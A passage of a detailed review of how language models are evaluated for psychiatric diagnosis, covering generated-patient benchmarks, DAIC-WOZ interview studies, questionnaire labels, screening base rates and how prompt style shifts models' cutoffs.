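Every model in the table did worse when it had to ask the questions itself. The interview scores are multiples of half a point, which implies 200 patients per run and a sampling error of about 7 points either way on the four-way task. Most of the drops on that task are larger than this error.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues blame poor information gathering, meaning that the models don't ask what they need to know. This is plausible, but one comparison in their own results suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Qwen3-32B had conducted the interviews that became the finished dialogues, following the same five-phase plan. It scored 43.8% on the four-way task when it read those dialogues, but 31.5% when it interviewed patients under that plan again, without the guideline look-up. The interviewer and the plan were the same, so something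 else must account for much of the 12-point gap. Perhaps the smoothing step made the finished dialogues easier to diagnose, or the 200 patients were harder to diagnose than the 1,000.

Language models also rated the interviews for qualities such as clinical competence and rapport. These ratings were weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, as their correlation with diagnostic results was 0.43. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, received the second-highest rating of the 13 models when following the five-phase plan but had the worst diagnostic results.

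The best interviewing model's top-ranked diagnosis was right for 37.5% of patients. That is only slightly better than diagnosing everyone with a depressive episode, which would get the main diagnosis right about 35% of the time. Models that read finished dialogues did better, at up to 49.2%.

### Cases built from the DSM's rules

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) starts from rules instead of patient records. Its developers turned the DSM criteria for 23 disorders into a map that links each disorder to its symptoms, required durations and rival diagnoses. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist checked the map. Three language models then wrote 24,750 English cases from it, each with four diagnoses to choose from. The cases come in four kinds:

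- **Chart summaries** (1,725) set out complete evidence for one disorder in medical language.
- **Patient accounts** (3,450) describe one disorder in everyday words and leave some symptoms out.
- **Unresolved pairs** (6,525) fit two rival disorders and omit the fact that would decide between them. The correct answer is to name both.
- **Resolved pairs** (13,050) include the deciding fact, so only one of the two rivals is correct.

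Models are prompted to give a single answer for the chart summaries and patient accounts, and one or more answers for the pairs, which are scored by exact match. None of the 24,750 cases tests comorbidity, because the two correct answers to an unresolved pair are alternative diagnoses. The benchmark tests whether a model identifies the right number of possible diagnoses.

| Model | Chart summaries | Patient accounts | Unresolved pairs | Resolved pairs | Overall |
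|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 88% | 9% | 78% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 84% | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 78% | 55% | 3% | 33% |

(Newer models have since replaced most of these, including all four commercial ones at the top.)

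The last three models, whose weights anyone can download, tended to name too many diagnoses, while the commercial models tended to name only one regardless of the evidence. On the resolved pairs, Gemma 3 27B included the correct diagnosis in 96% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93%. But Claude gave only the correct diagnosis in 75% of cases, while Gemma did so in 9%, usually because it failed to rule out other disorders.

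On the unresolved pairs, Claude found 58% of the correct diagnoses. A model that always named exactly one of the two would find 50%. Claude tended to name only one diagnosis, which helped it on the resolved pairs but hurt it on these.

The overall score, and therefore the ranking, favours models that commit to one answer, because there are twice as many resolved as unresolved pairs. If the two kinds of pair counted equally and the other cases were excluded, Claude would lead Qwen3-235B by 4 points (45% to 41%) instead of the 16 in the table (63% to 47%).

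The developers then changed only the instruction on the resolved pairs. All the models did well when told to choose one answer and much worse when asked for "one or more" or for all that apply. So the models could usually tell which of the two diagnoses fitted better, but not whether the other was still possible. A clinician has to make that second judgement without being told how many disorders the patient has.

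*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 106 human-written teaching cases from a DSM casebook, rather than on generated cases. About 40% of the cases have two or more diagnoses, and the casebook lists an average of 1.54 per case. The models were asked to list diagnoses without being told how many, and they averaged between 1.73 and 2.42 per case. They found most of the casebook's diagnoses (sensitivity 0.75 to 0.82) but added many others (positive predictive value 0.53 to 0.76).

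Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It missed valid alternatives in the unresolved pairs but gave too many diagnoses on the casebook, so how many it gives seems to depend on how researchers pose the question.

Sarma and colleagues also tried a check that imitates the DSM's exclusion rules. For each pair of diagnoses a model had given, they asked the model whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. The check removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 correct ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had given the most diagnoses, and 8 wrong and 9 correct ones for OpenAI's o3-pro, which had given the fewest. It is worthwhile for a model that names too many disorders, but it did little for o3-pro, the most accurate model.

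### Problems with generated patients

Unrealistic generated patients can lower or raise a model's score. Xu, Zhou and colleagues had language models rate how lifelike their simulated patients were, on a scale up to 5. The version they chose scored 4.67, and transcripts of real patients scored 4.30. A high rating mostly shows that the simulated patient followed its instructions, because the two prompts overlap. The rating prompt describes real patients as brief, restrained and plain-spoken, and the simulated patient's prompt specifies the same qualities, with some of the same example phrases.

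The generated dialogues may also contain patterns unrelated to psychiatry. Xu, Zhou and colleagues included simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict diagnoses from weighted word frequencies. On the generated dialogues, one of these had the best average over all the diagnostic measures, at 0.533, ahead of the best language model at 0.521. On the real Shanghai patients, it fell to 0.491 and Qwen3-32B led with 0.548. The classifier may have learned wording patterns that the generator introduced, or it may have done worse on real patients because it had fewer real cases to learn from.

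Language models that read finished transcripts did about as well on real patients as on generated ones. Qwen3-32B's top-ranked diagnosis was right for 47.2% of the real patients and 47.0% of the generated ones. In interviews with simulated patients under one interview strategy, its top-ranked diagnosis was right 47.0% of the time when the patients worked from real records and dialogues, but 26.5% of the time when they worked from generated records. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that real patients have more typical symptoms. If so, the generated patients' less typical symptoms partly explain the low interview scores.

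They also compare twelve-way accuracies of up to 47.0% on real records with lower figures on generated ones, but the comparison is doubtful because the two sets of accuracies seem to follow different scoring rules. Accuracy equals the top-ranked figure in all 25 runs on the real records, but the two differ widely on the generated records.

To guard against models that have seen the answers in training, LingxiDiagBench's developers keep the real records and a hidden test set on their own servers, according to its *About the benchmark* page.

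A model can score low on *MENTALBENCH* by following the DSM too closely. One example printed in the paper is a resolved pair, which should have one definite answer. It describes major depression with only four of the nine symptoms, although the criteria require five. The developers left symptoms out on purpose because real patients rarely list them all, and the experts judged the resulting cases plausible. The label is still a best guess, because the symptoms given don't meet the criteria.

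The unresolved pairs have a more serious problem. The prompt that generated them specifies a patient who lacks definitive criteria for either disorder, but the correct answer names both. In one example, the answer is generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, although the patient, a restaurant worker, reports no compulsions and has worried for only three or four months, short of the six that generalised anxiety disorder requires. Other pairs, such as major depression and bipolar I disorder, cannot be diagnosed together. A model that interprets the question as "which disorders does this patient have?" could reasonably name only one, so some of the commercial models' errors may come from the wording. The two experts also gave these cases their lowest marks for diagnostic validity, 4.20 and 4.02 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for every other kind of case.

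The checked map may still contain mistakes. The printed list of symptoms repeats the description of suicidal thoughts under generalised worry. If the map has the same error, some of the anxious patients will have reported suicidal thoughts.

The developers tested whether a model did better on cases generated by itself or a closely related model, and found differences of less than two percentage points. This rules out a large advantage, but not the possibility that all three generators write in a way that real patients don't.

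High scores on the chart summaries may overstate how well models would do in a consultation. The summaries present all the evidence in clinical language, and even small models scored around 90% on them. Lokadjaja and colleagues likewise found that language models generally do well on written case descriptions. In a consultation, someone first has to put the patient's words into clinical language. When the cases switched to patients' accounts, models under 30 billion parameters lost 10.6 points on average, and larger models lost 3.7.

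Neither benchmark contains many cases designed around true comorbidity. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such cases in *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn posts by Reddit users who said they had several diagnoses into 502 medical records, then generated 3,000 interviews from those records. The interviews follow the SCID, and psychiatrists reviewed the results.

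The labels still come from what people wrote about themselves, and 139 of the 502 records list both major depression and bipolar disorder. Someone could easily have received both diagnoses years apart. But under the DSM the later diagnosis replaces the earlier one, so exact-match scoring would mark a model wrong for applying this rule.

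## Results on recorded interviews with separately assessed participants

Real participants, unlike generated patients, need someone to assess them, and that assessment should be separate from the conversation the model reads. If an interviewer asks about every symptom and then records a diagnosis, the transcript contains most of the information needed to reach that diagnosis.

### Interviews that never ask about symptoms

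In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five models on interviews with 555 adults at Kent State University in Ohio. The interviewers asked about stressful experiences, emotions, coping and support from other people, but not about symptoms. In one version of the interview, they asked participants to describe the previous day, a very good event, a very bad event, a time they felt accepted and a time they felt rejected.

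A clinician also assessed each participant with a SCID. By this assessment, 81 people (14.6%) had major depression, 150 (27.0%) had an anxiety disorder, 125 (22.5%) had PTSD and 286 (51.7%) had at least one current disorder. The first three figures add up to 356 diagnoses among no more than 286 people, so at least 35 participants had two or more disorders. But Zhu and colleagues prompted the models about one disorder at a time and don't report how often a model got all of a person's disorders right.

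In each prompt, Zhu and colleagues instructed the model to explain in two or three sentences whether the participant showed signs of the disorder, and then to answer yes or no. They call this zero-shot prompting, but it amounts to a short chain-of-thought prompt. They did not compare it with a prompt for the yes-or-no answer alone.

| Accuracy | Anxiety disorder | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
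|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Same answer for everyone | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The last row shows the results of a program that ignores the interview and always gives the more common answer ("no" for the three specific disorders, "yes" for any disorder). On depression, it is right for 474 of 555 people, or 85.4%. GPT-4.1 Mini, the best model, was right for about three more people, and no model beat the program on anxiety.

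The models' answers were still better than chance, though weakly. MCC, which is 0 at chance level, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 across the models and disorders. The accuracy ranking may partly reflect how often each model answered "yes". GPT-4.1 Mini ranked first on all three specific disorders and last on "any disorder", the one task where half the participants should get a "yes". A model that seldom answers "yes" would produce that pattern.

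### What a flag would mean in a clinic

Zhu and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity for each model, but accuracy and MCC together limit the possible values. With an accuracy of 0.86 and an MCC no higher than 0.38, GPT-4.1 Mini found at most 34 of the 81 depressed participants, a sensitivity of 42%. In that case, it would also have flagged 33 of the 474 others, a specificity of 93%. Its actual sensitivity could be much lower. By the same calculation, LLaMA 3 could have reached a sensitivity of about 65% despite its lower accuracy, and it might then be the better screening tool.

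In GPT-4.1 Mini's best case, 34 of the 67 people it flagged in the study would have depression, a positive predictive value of 51%. Depression is less common in primary care than in this sample, but more common than in the general population, where the World Health Organization estimates that 5.7% of adults have it. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients are depressed and that 1,000 patients talk to an interviewer in the same way.

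| Among 1,000 patients | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 63 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 58 | 837 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 40% of the flagged patients have depression, and the model misses more than half of the patients with depression. At the general-population rate of 5.7%, the share of flagged patients who have depression (the positive predictive value) would be about 27%. A clinic could tolerate the false alarms if someone followed up each flag with a proper assessment. The 58 missed patients are the more serious problem, since nobody would follow them up.

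### What the model wrote when it missed a case

To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed people, Zhu and colleagues searched its explanations for keywords about symptoms, impaired functioning and what they call protective context (coping, social support and preserved functioning). They compared the explanations for people it correctly flagged with those for people it missed.

| Average keywords per explanation (flagged / missed) | Symptoms | Impairment | Protective context |
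|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 3.52 / 4.20* | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 1.28* |
| Depression | 3.35 / 3.69 | 0.57 / 0.16* | 0.78 / 1.33 |
| PTSD | 4.67 / 6.34* | 0.46 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 1.17 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

For anxiety and PTSD, the model's explanations contained more symptom words in the cases it missed than in those it correctly flagged. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often recognised the symptoms but discounted them when the person was also coping, working or well supported. The evidence for this is weaker for depression, where the only clear difference is that the model mentioned impairment less often in the cases it missed.

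A simpler reason for at least some of the extra symptom words may be that the search counted denied symptoms. The only model explanation that Zhu and colleagues print in full ends in a "no" and lists low mood, anhedonia and hopelessness as symptoms the participant did not report. All three terms are on the symptom keyword list, so unless the search excluded denied symptoms, an explanation that rules out five symptoms would count as full of symptom evidence. This would also account for an odd result in the statistical model fitted to GPT-4.1 Mini's answers, in which more symptom words went with fewer positive answers for all three disorders. Some of the protective keywords are doubtful too. "Therapy", "therapist" and "counseling" count as coping, although people in therapy may well have a disorder.

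The interview questions probably contributed. They were about coping and support, so the transcripts would contain protective details almost by design, while symptoms came up only if participants volunteered them. It was reasonable for the model to consider these details, because people whose explanations contained more protective keywords were also less likely to have depression according to the SCID.

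Zhu and colleagues warn against reading these explanations as evidence of the model's internal reasoning. Researchers could test whether mentions of coping cause missed cases by removing those passages from the transcripts and seeing whether the answers change, but Zhu and colleagues didn't do this.

### Men and women

All five models were more accurate at detecting depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women, a gap of 9 points with a sampling error of about 6 points either way.

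Accuracy depends on how common depression is in each group, so a gap can appear even if the model treats men and women identically. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, then

accuracy for men − accuracy for women = (depression rate in women − depression rate in men) × (specificity − sensitivity).

Zhu and colleagues don't give the depression rate by sex, but surveys usually find depression one and a half to two times as common in women as in men. If depression was twice as common in women here, about 19.5% of the women and 9.7% of the men were depressed. A program that answered "no" for everyone would then score 0.90 for men and 0.81 for women, almost exactly GPT-4.1 Mini's results.

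GPT-4.1 Mini didn't answer "no" to everyone, so the formula gives a smaller effect than it would for a model that did. With a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 93%, the doubled rate would produce a gap of 5 points, and a rate one and a half times as high would produce 3. If the model's sensitivity was much lower than 42%, base rates could explain nearly all of its gap. A doubled rate would account for only about 6 points of LLaMA 3's 17-point gap (0.89 against 0.72), so LLaMA 3 probably judged women's interviews less well. Sensitivity and specificity for each sex would show whether either model did.

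### Interviews that ask about every symptom

Models do far better when the interviewer goes through the symptoms. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, using two interviews with each of 110 people recruited at a university. The first was a life-history interview about work, relationships, health and plans, much like a first appointment. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions based on the DSM criteria for depression, and the interviewer's count of "yes" answers was the reference label. Three models then estimated this count from each transcript.

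| GPT-4 Turbo's results | Diagnostic interview | Life-history interview |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the interviewer's symptom count | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Symptoms found (sensitivity) | 88% | 40% |
| Reported symptoms that were correct (positive predictive value) | 90% | 37% |
| Correlation with the participant's own PHQ-9 score | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The first column mostly tests reading, because a participant who answers "yes" to a question about trouble sleeping supplies both the evidence and the label. Li and colleagues call this a "mirror" evaluation and argue that it is a useful measure of whether a model can act as a second rater, but doesn't measure whether it can detect depression in other conversations. When they compared the models' estimates with the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately, the advantage of the diagnostic interview disappeared.

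The life-history correlation of 0.55 with the PHQ-9 is nearly as high as the 0.58 for the interviewer's own symptom count. But a model that ranks people reasonably well can still be wrong about individual symptoms. Nearly two thirds of the symptoms that GPT-4 Turbo reported from the life histories were errors, so it would have had trouble applying the DSM's rule that major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms.

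Li and colleagues name *LlaMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a mirror evaluation. The study used 236 recorded interviews with 140 patients who had serious mental illness. Research assistants conducted the interviews, which lasted about half an hour, and scored each patient on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). The MADRS has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a total of up to 60. Unlike the PHQ-9, it relies on a trained rater's judgement, and one item covers how sad the patient looks.

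Software transcribed the recording, then Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, separated the two speakers and matched each of the interviewer's questions to a MADRS item. For each item, the model read the matching passages, a definition of the item and examples of each score, then gave a score with a short justification and supporting quotations.

The model's total score was off by 3.69 points on average. The error rose to 4.90 when Kebe and colleagues used the whole transcript for every item. With a cutoff of 20 points, the model classified 88% of the interviews correctly, in a sample that the cutoff split almost evenly. It did best on appetite (an average error of 0.38 points) and worst on apparent sadness (0.89), which a transcript can't show. In one published example, a patient said that staff had asked a couple of times whether the patient was okay, but that the past two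 days had been good. The model scored apparent sadness as 4, and the research assistant, who could see the patient, scored it as 0.

Kebe and colleagues describe the agreement as near-human. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.96 for the total score, compared with 0.98 between human raters in an earlier study. The comparison slightly favors the model, because they used a version of the statistic that ignores constant differences, so a model that gave every patient five points too many would not lower the correlation. The human figures also come from different patients. The size of the model's errors varied with the assistant who had done the scoring, by as much as 0.85 points on a single item, so some of the errors may be differences between the assistants.

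LlaMADRS is therefore good evidence that a model can fill in a rating scale after someone has asked the scale's questions. Such a model could save clinicians time or catch scoring mistakes. The study doesn't test detection, because a trained person had already asked every patient about all the symptoms. It also doesn't cover comorbidity, because Kebe and colleagues left out the mania and psychosis scales included in the same interviews.

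### DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC

Most research on detecting depression in interviews uses a single family of recordings. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review in which 73 of 131 published performance estimates came from these recordings.

The original set, DAIC-WOZ, contains 189 English interviews with US military veterans and members of the public in the Los Angeles area. An animated character called Ellie asks the questions, and a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 prepared prompts (hence "WOZ", for Wizard of Oz). She asks about daily life, sleep and past mental health problems, but does not go through the DSM criteria. The extended set, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which Ellie runs automatically, for a total of 275. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview, so the label is separate from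 the conversation, which makes the test more meaningful than a mirror evaluation.

The label is only a questionnaire score, though. By the usual cutoff of 10, 30% of the DAIC-WOZ participants and 34% of the 86 later ones counted as depressed. A diagnostic interview such as the SCID would probably have confirmed far fewer, since Levis and colleagues found that the closely related PHQ-9 yields about twice as many cases as the SCID.

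Researchers disagree on who counts as depressed under the questionnaire. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) sets the cutoff above 10 instead of at 10. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, found six participants whose yes/no label contradicted their score. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, count 42 depressed participants out of 186, while Lin counts 57 out of 189. The training and development portions of DAIC-WOZ contain exactly 42 depressed participants, so Junias and colleagues may have treated the test participants as not depressed.

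The datasets are also small, and researchers usually report results on an even smaller official test portion. E-DAIC's test portion has 56 people, so an accuracy of 75% has a sampling error of about 11 points either way. Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 versions of a classifier and compared their rankings on the official test portion with those on the other 219 participants. The best version on the 219 came twentieth on the official test. The version that came first on the official test kept first place in only 32% of random resamplings. The same sampling error affects the many prompt experiments run on these interviews.

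Ishikawa and Duke used all 275 participants to get a more reliable estimate. They prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate the PHQ-8 answers and give a probability of depression. For each participant, they used the probability cutoff that had worked best on everyone else. The model identified 58 of the 86 people who screened positive on the questionnaire (67%) and classified 138 of the 189 others as not depressed (73%).

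The model's accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for answering "no" every time. At the hypothetical clinic where 10% of patients are depressed, only 22% of the people it flagged would have depression. The best cutoff was a probability of about 0.15. At 0.5, the cutoff one might expect, the model would have flagged far too few people in this dataset, even though it ranked them fairly well by likelihood of depression.

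### Do the interviewer's questions give the answer away?

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, raised a more basic doubt about the dataset. They trained classifiers on either the participants' answers alone or Ellie's prompts alone, and those trained on Ellie's prompts did better. One kind of classifier reached an average F1 of 0.88 on her prompts and 0.85 on the participants' answers, and another reached 0.84 and 0.72.

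The reason is that when a participant mentions a past diagnosis, Ellie asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A classifier can learn to associate these questions with a positive label and ignore everything the participant says. One classifier scored 0.84 on the second half of the interviews, where such questions appear, and 0.60 on the first half.

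These results come from 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the held-out test portions, with mixed results. A Longformer classifier did worse on Ellie's prompts than on the participants' answers in DAIC-WOZ (0.53 against 0.68) but better in E-DAIC (0.56 against 0.40). The shortcut exists, but how much it inflates scores depends on the classifier and the dataset.

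A prompted model never sees the labels, so it can't learn from them that one of Ellie's questions gives away the label. But it might infer this from the meaning of a question like "how long ago were you diagnosed?" Lin tested this in 2026 with eleven open models, the largest of which had 21 billion parameters. From Ellie's questions alone, the median model reached an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random participant with a positive questionnaire than to one without, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across all 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method that Lin tried on the participants' speech or the full dialogue, the median AUC was 0.75.

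So the questions leak some information to prompted models, but too little to explain most of their performance. Larger models might pick up more from the questions. Lin's models also answered without writing out any reasoning.

The cutoff was the greater problem for prompted models. Depending on the combination, Lin's models flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the participants. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people equally well, but out of 100 people with 30 positive questionnaires, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. After Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset the cutoffs, average accuracy on the rest rose from 61% to 75%, but two models would still disagree on one participant in five.

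Lin also compared the models' scores with the participants' answers to a PTSD questionnaire. Only 4% of the combinations tracked depression significantly more closely than PTSD. The depression and PTSD questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so even a perfect depression detector would have tracked PTSD closely. A model that does well on DAIC-WOZ may be recognising distress in general, and researchers can't distinguish that from recognising depression using these recordings.

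## Experiments comparing answer-only, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

Rewording a prompt takes little effort, so it is an obvious way to try to fix the unstable cutoffs that Lin found. A new prompt could help the model rank people more accurately by how ill they are, or it could move the cutoff at which the model answers "yes". Most published scores don't separate these two effects, and much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from the cutoff.

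### Six comparisons on fixed data

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, Merzougui, Dias and colleagues compared answer-only, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on DAIC-WOZ. Five models estimated each participant's eight PHQ-8 answers, and the sum gave a severity score and a yes/no verdict on depression. The few-shot prompts contained up to three solved cases. The team also fine-tuned several models on labelled interviews.

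In *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*, Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025) ran the three prompts on the same recordings with one model, Llama 3.1 405B, but looked for PTSD. Their reference labels came from a PTSD questionnaire, on which 56 of the 189 participants counted as cases.

Two studies each compared only two kinds of prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (Xian, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 with an answer-only and a few-shot prompt on 219 English and 78 Chinese interviews. *Enhancing Depression Detection with Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with and without a four-stage chain-of-thought prompt on the 56 test interviews of E-DAIC.

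*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. They answered on-screen questions aloud for an average of about seven and a half minutes and filled in a 17-item PTSD questionnaire. Eleven models then estimated each person's questionnaire score from the transcripts of their spoken answers.

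The newest comparison is Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, who replaced a single prompt with a chain of prompts that splits the interview into themes. They tried it on 21 open models. (Jin and colleagues used one prompt per task in PsyEval, so that benchmark has no comparison to add.)

| Study and sample | Model | Measure | Answer-only | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
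| Merzougui and colleagues, 47 people | Gemini 2.0 Flash | F1 / error in points | 0.84 / 3.47 | 0.75 / 3.23 | 0.74 / 3.19 |
| | Mistral 7B | same | 0.78 / 3.45 | 0.60 / 3.93 | 0.70 / 3.68 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | same | 0.69 / 4.02 | 0.71 / 3.40 | 0.64 / 2.89 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | same | 0.64 / 3.49 | 0.51 / 3.66 | 0.66 / 3.43 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | same | 0.62 / 3.17 | 0.49 / 4.43 | 0.62 / 3.79 |
| Chen and colleagues, 189 people, PTSD | Llama 3.1 405B | F1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
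| Xian and colleagues, 219 English interviews | DeepSeek-V3 | Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.74 | – |
| Xian and colleagues, 78 Chinese interviews | DeepSeek-V3 | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.74 | – |
| Teng and colleagues, 56 people | GPT-4o | Error in points | 3.47 | – | 3.37 |
| | o3-mini | same | 3.84 | – | 3.68 |
| | Qwen2.5-Max | same | 4.33 | – | 4.07 |
| | QwQ-32B | same | 4.23 | – | 3.55 |
| Kaliosis and colleagues, 1,437 people, PTSD | GPT-5 | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 or 0.48 | – |
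| | Llama 3.1 70B | same | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | same | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| | o3-mini | same | 0.38 | 0.35 | – |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | same | 0.37 | 0.32 | – |
| | gpt-oss-120b | same | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | GPT-4o mini | same | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Lyu and colleagues, 47 people | Average of 21 open models | F1 | 0.61 | – | 0.68 |

(A lower error is better. For every other measure, higher is better. The F1 scores for depression are plain averages over the two groups.)

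Few-shot prompts have the weaker record. They lowered F1 for four of Merzougui's five models and lowered the correlation for five of the seven models that the table lists from Kaliosis and colleagues. GPT-5 may be an exception, but their paper reports its few-shot correlation as 0.475 in one table and 0.438 in another. If the lower figure is correct, the solved examples made no difference.

Results for chain-of-thought prompts conflict. Teng and colleagues found an improvement in all four models, and Lyu and colleagues in 19 of 21, but Kaliosis and colleagues found almost no improvement. In Merzougui's results, these prompts reduced the average error for three of the five models and lowered F1 for three. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama showed both changes.

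On these interviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash with an answer-only prompt outperformed Merzougui's best fine-tuned model, with an F1 of 0.84 versus 0.74.

### How a prompt can reduce the error and miss more people

The scores that Merzougui and colleagues report are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. The DAIC-WOZ test portion has 47 people, and the scores that Lyu and colleagues report for it fit a split of 14 depressed and 33 not depressed. With that split, the pairs of F1 and accuracy give these results:

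| Model | Answer-only: depressed people found (of 14) | Answer-only: others wrongly flagged (of 33) | Chain-of-thought: found | Chain-of-thought: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 or 14 | 6 or 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Writing out its reasoning made Gemini 2.0 Flash miss half of the depressed people, compared with at most one when it didn't. Its accuracy hardly changed (40 correct answers against 38) because it also raised fewer false alarms. For screening, this result is much worse than the accuracy suggests.

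The counts may also explain why the error and F1 moved in opposite directions. Most participants in these recordings have low scores, and 41 of the 56 in the E-DAIC test portion score below 10. A prompt that makes a model more sceptical lowers its estimates for everyone. This reduces the average error by bringing most estimates closer to the true scores, but it also pushes some depressed people under the cutoff.

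Scepticism probably doesn't explain all of the improvement that Teng and colleagues found. They also report the concordance correlation coefficient, which is

2 × covariance / (variance of the estimates + variance of the true scores + squared difference between the two averages).

Unlike the ordinary correlation, the concordance correlation coefficient falls when the estimates are too low overall or too bunched together. It rose for all four models, including from 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-4o and from 0.60 to 0.71 for QwQ-32B. But Teng and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity, so it is unclear whether their prompt helped the models identify more of the depressed people.

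### What solved cases change

Chen and colleagues put two solved cases in their few-shot prompt, a participant with the highest score on the PTSD questionnaire and one with the lowest. Going by the published recall and precision, the answer-only prompt flagged 78 of the 189 people and found 44 of the 56 with PTSD. The few-shot prompt flagged 107 of the 187 people not used as examples and found 51 of the 55 with PTSD. But it did worse on the 32 people just below the questionnaire's cutoff, correctly classifying 7 of them as not having PTSD, compared with 18 for the answer-only prompt.

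The choice of examples could explain this, because the negative case had almost no symptoms, so anyone with a moderate number of them resembles the positive case more. The balance of the examples could also explain it, because language models can reproduce the proportion of each label in their examples. Half of the examples here were positive, and the model flagged 57% of people, although only 30% had PTSD. Chen and colleagues tried only one pair of examples, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

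The solved cases did improve the ranking, raising the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88. When Chen and colleagues raised the probability cutoff from 0.5 to 0.985, the few-shot F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.71, the best result of any prompt. They chose that cutoff using the same participants' labels, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller for new people. The same adjustment did little for the other two prompts.

Merzougui's few-shot results err in the other direction. Four of the five models did best with a single example, which can't represent both classes and in this dataset more often shows someone who is not depressed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores are consistent with it flagging about four of the 47 people and finding about two of the 14 who were depressed. The choice of examples probably matters a great deal, since Mistral's F1 averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs with different random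 seeds.

Kaliosis and colleagues chose their three examples more carefully, using cases at the 25th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the actual scores. In early experiments, this helped more consistently than using cases spread evenly over the range of scores. The average error still rose for all seven models in the table. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 10.95 to 15.93 points, while the correlation stayed the same.

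Since the ranking held up, Kaliosis and colleagues could correct the error by rescaling the estimates:

new estimate = (estimate − average estimate) / SD of estimates × SD of true scores + average true score.

After rescaling, Llama's error was 8.22 points with examples and 8.25 without, so almost all of the harm done by the examples was a shift in scale. Rescaling can undo that shift if someone knows the distribution of scores among the people being assessed, but a clinic that hasn't used the questionnaire before wouldn't know it.

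Describing the expected distribution of scores in the prompt worked better than showing example cases. When the model estimated the total score directly with no examples in the prompt, the description cut the error from 11.02 to 7.80 points. Adding the three example cases to the description raised the error to 9.18.

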